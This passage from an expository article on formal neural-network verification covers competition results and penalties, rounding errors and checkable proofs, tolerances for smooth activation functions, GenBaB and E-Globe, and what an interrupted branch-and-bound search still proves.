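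A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, is based on the hardness proof from the first section. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, answered all 100 correctly. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark.

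The penalty counts overstate the number of false proofs, because they also include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, received 955 penalties, and its developer says that a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, eight were on SoundnessBench and 86 on the text classifiers. The totals do not show how many of these were for false proofs, or whether α,β-CROWN's single penalty was.

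In another respect, the counts are too low. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by local search, and reports a proof if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, but the competition still credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 and α,β-CROWN 127. ACT's transformer results may be correct, but the competition was unlikely to expose an error in them. The benchmark's proposers had removed almost every property for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. The rescaling gave ACT 100 points on the transformer benchmark and α,β-CROWN 61.5, which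 accounts for most of the points the winner lost overall.

A completeness theorem also doesn't rule out bugs in the implementation. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second without a penalty. That is good evidence that the verifier works on these benchmarks, but it doesn't prove the code correct.

### The price of safer answers

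One remedy for rounding is to compute the largest possible rounding error and subtract it from each lower bound, loosening the bound slightly. The formula above requires the sum of the absolute values |aᵢxᵢ| as well as the sum itself, so a straightforward version needs a second matrix product for each one in the backward pass, which would roughly double the arithmetic. Switching to 64-bit numbers makes the subtracted amount negligible for most purposes, but it doubles the memory for every coefficient and slope, and many graphics cards are much slower in 64-bit arithmetic.

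PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited the claim to its CPU mode. They entered PyRAT on a CPU machine in 2025 and on a GPU machine in 2026. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, on a CPU or a GPU.

The other remedy is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list every closed sub-domain with its splits, slopes α and multipliers β. The checker would confirm that the sub-domains cover the box, then recompute each bound once with safe rounding. It would not need to repeat the gradient steps or search for good splits, so it could do far fewer bounding passes than the verifier.

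The size of the proof is a bigger problem. On the Base network, β-CROWN visited an average of about 208,000 branches per property. If half of these are closed sub-domains and the proof stores 3,172 slopes as 32-bit numbers for each, it needs about 1.3 GB. Storing slopes only for unstable neurons would reduce this, while including proofs of the hidden-layer bounds would add to it. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but not differences between the mathematical network and the program that runs it.

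### Why smooth functions need a tolerance

The search is finite for ReLU networks because splitting a neuron once makes it exactly linear on each side of the split. A smooth function such as the sigmoid stays curved on every piece, however small, so straight lines never fit it exactly.

The always-zero network shows the difference. Replace both ReLUs by squaring, so that

f(x) = x² − x²

for x between −1 and 1. On an interval from a to b, the best lower line for x² is the tangent at the midpoint, and the best upper line is the chord between the endpoints. Both have slope a + b, so x cancels, and the lower bound on f is

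−(b − a)²/4.

Each time the verifier halves the interval, the error falls by a factor of four:

| Halvings | Intervals | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.0625 |
| 7 | 128 | about −0.00006 |

The bound never reaches zero, so the search never proves that f ≥ 0, even though this is true. With ReLUs, a single split on the right neuron was enough to prove it.

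In practice, the search is complete up to a tolerance ε > 0, which here is an allowed error in the output rather than the size of a perturbation. If the relaxation error shrinks to zero as the pieces shrink, a finite search can either find an input with f(x) < 0 or prove that f(x) ≥ −ε everywhere. If the minimum of f is above zero, the search can prove that f(x) ≥ 0. Without the tolerance, it can run forever only if the minimum is exactly zero. The number of pieces may still be enormous, because halving the range of each of n inputs reduces the error by a factor of about four but creates 2ⁿ times as many pieces.

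### GenBaB and control systems

GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends branch and bound to general non-linear functions and is part of α,β-CROWN. A ReLU is naturally split at zero, but a sigmoid or a sine can be split anywhere. According to Brix and colleagues' competition report, GenBaB uses this freedom to choose better splits.

The vision-transformer benchmark came from that work. Its two networks have only two or three layers, and every pixel can vary by 1/255. After the proposers removed the properties that a CROWN-like method could prove, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 within 100 seconds each. On a power-grid benchmark with sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, it solved 68 of 69 instances, while third-place NeuralSAT solved 48.

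Control problems often involve smooth functions because the verifier has to include the physics of the controlled system. In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether the controller of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions is stable. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The whole problem then contains only ReLUs, so finite completeness holds again. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine. However, a proof obtained this way applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would also require a proven bound on the difference between the two.

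### E-Globe: closing the gap from both sides

A verifier can also aim for a tolerance from the start. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, search for the minimum of f itself and stop once they have confined it to an interval of width ε. The lower end comes from β-CROWN. The upper end comes from a non-linear program that describes each ReLU exactly. For a neuron with input h and output g, the program uses two variables p and q:

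h = p − q, g = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

The last condition forces p or q to be zero, so p = h and q = 0 if h is positive, and p = 0 and q = −h if h is negative. Any solution of these equations is therefore an actual input with its actual output, and its value of f is an upper bound on the minimum. This bound may be too high because the solver finds only a local minimum.

The search can therefore also stop when its upper and lower bounds differ by at most ε, which may leave the property undecided. In the small network from the first section, the input x = 0 gives an upper bound of 0, and the lower bound before any split is −0.25. With ε = 0.3, the search could stop there, having shown that the minimum lies between −0.25 and 0 but not whether f ≥ 0. For this reason, Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as an incomplete verifier.

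For numerical reasons, they relax the last condition to p·q ≤ t, with t between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and report that this changes the upper bound by less than 10⁻⁵. In principle, the effect on one neuron can be larger. With h = 0 and t = 10⁻⁸, the program may set p and q to 10⁻⁴ each, so the neuron outputs 10⁻⁴ instead of 0. Running the actual network on the solution's input gives the output without this error.

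Each split changes only a few equations, so the solver can start from its previous solution, which makes it up to ten times as fast. E-Globe also uses the solution to identify which neurons are active near the suspected minimum and to choose the next split. On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, E-Globe's upper bounds were markedly tighter than those from projected gradient descent, over perturbation sizes spanning up to three orders of magnitude.

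### What an interrupted search is worth

Completeness may have little practical value in hard cases, where the search can reach its deadline before it finds an answer. Even then, the search provides a lower bound for the whole box, and apart from rounding, this bound is sound however early the search stops.

This bound can be useful even if it is negative. For the aircraft property in the first section, f was 1500 minus the network's score for "clear of conflict". If the search stops with a bound of −5, the score is at most 1505 for every input in the region. An engineer may accept this limit or repeat the run with 1505 in the specification, although the first run has already proved that version.

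The same holds for a whole test set. The 60.3% of images that α,β-CROWN certified on the wide CIFAR-10 network are robust regardless of what the timed-out runs would have shown. Sometimes a complete search is barely needed. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 instances without splitting.
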